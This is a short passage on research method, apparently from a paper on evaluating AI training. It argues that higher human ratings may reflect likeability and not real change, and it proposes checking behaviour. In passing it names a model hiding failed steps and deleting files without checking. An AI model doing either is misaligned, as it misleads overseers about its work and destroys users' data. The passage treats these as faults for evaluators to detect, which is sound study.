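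Higher human ratings alone would not show whether a general factor is a method factor or a real disposition. Orehek and colleagues randomly assigned people to drink either alcohol or a non-alcoholic drink, and observers then judged their behaviour. The observers described those who had drunk alcohol more positively overall, but no more accurately. Training could likewise make a model more likeable without changing how honest or careful it is.

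If the ratings rise but the model still hides failed steps and deletes files without checking, the researcher should report a change in style. If the model also admits more mistakes, checks more often and treats users more considerately in tasks, the shared rise across the ratings is probably the main result of the training, and the researcher should report it as a general improvement rather than correct for it.
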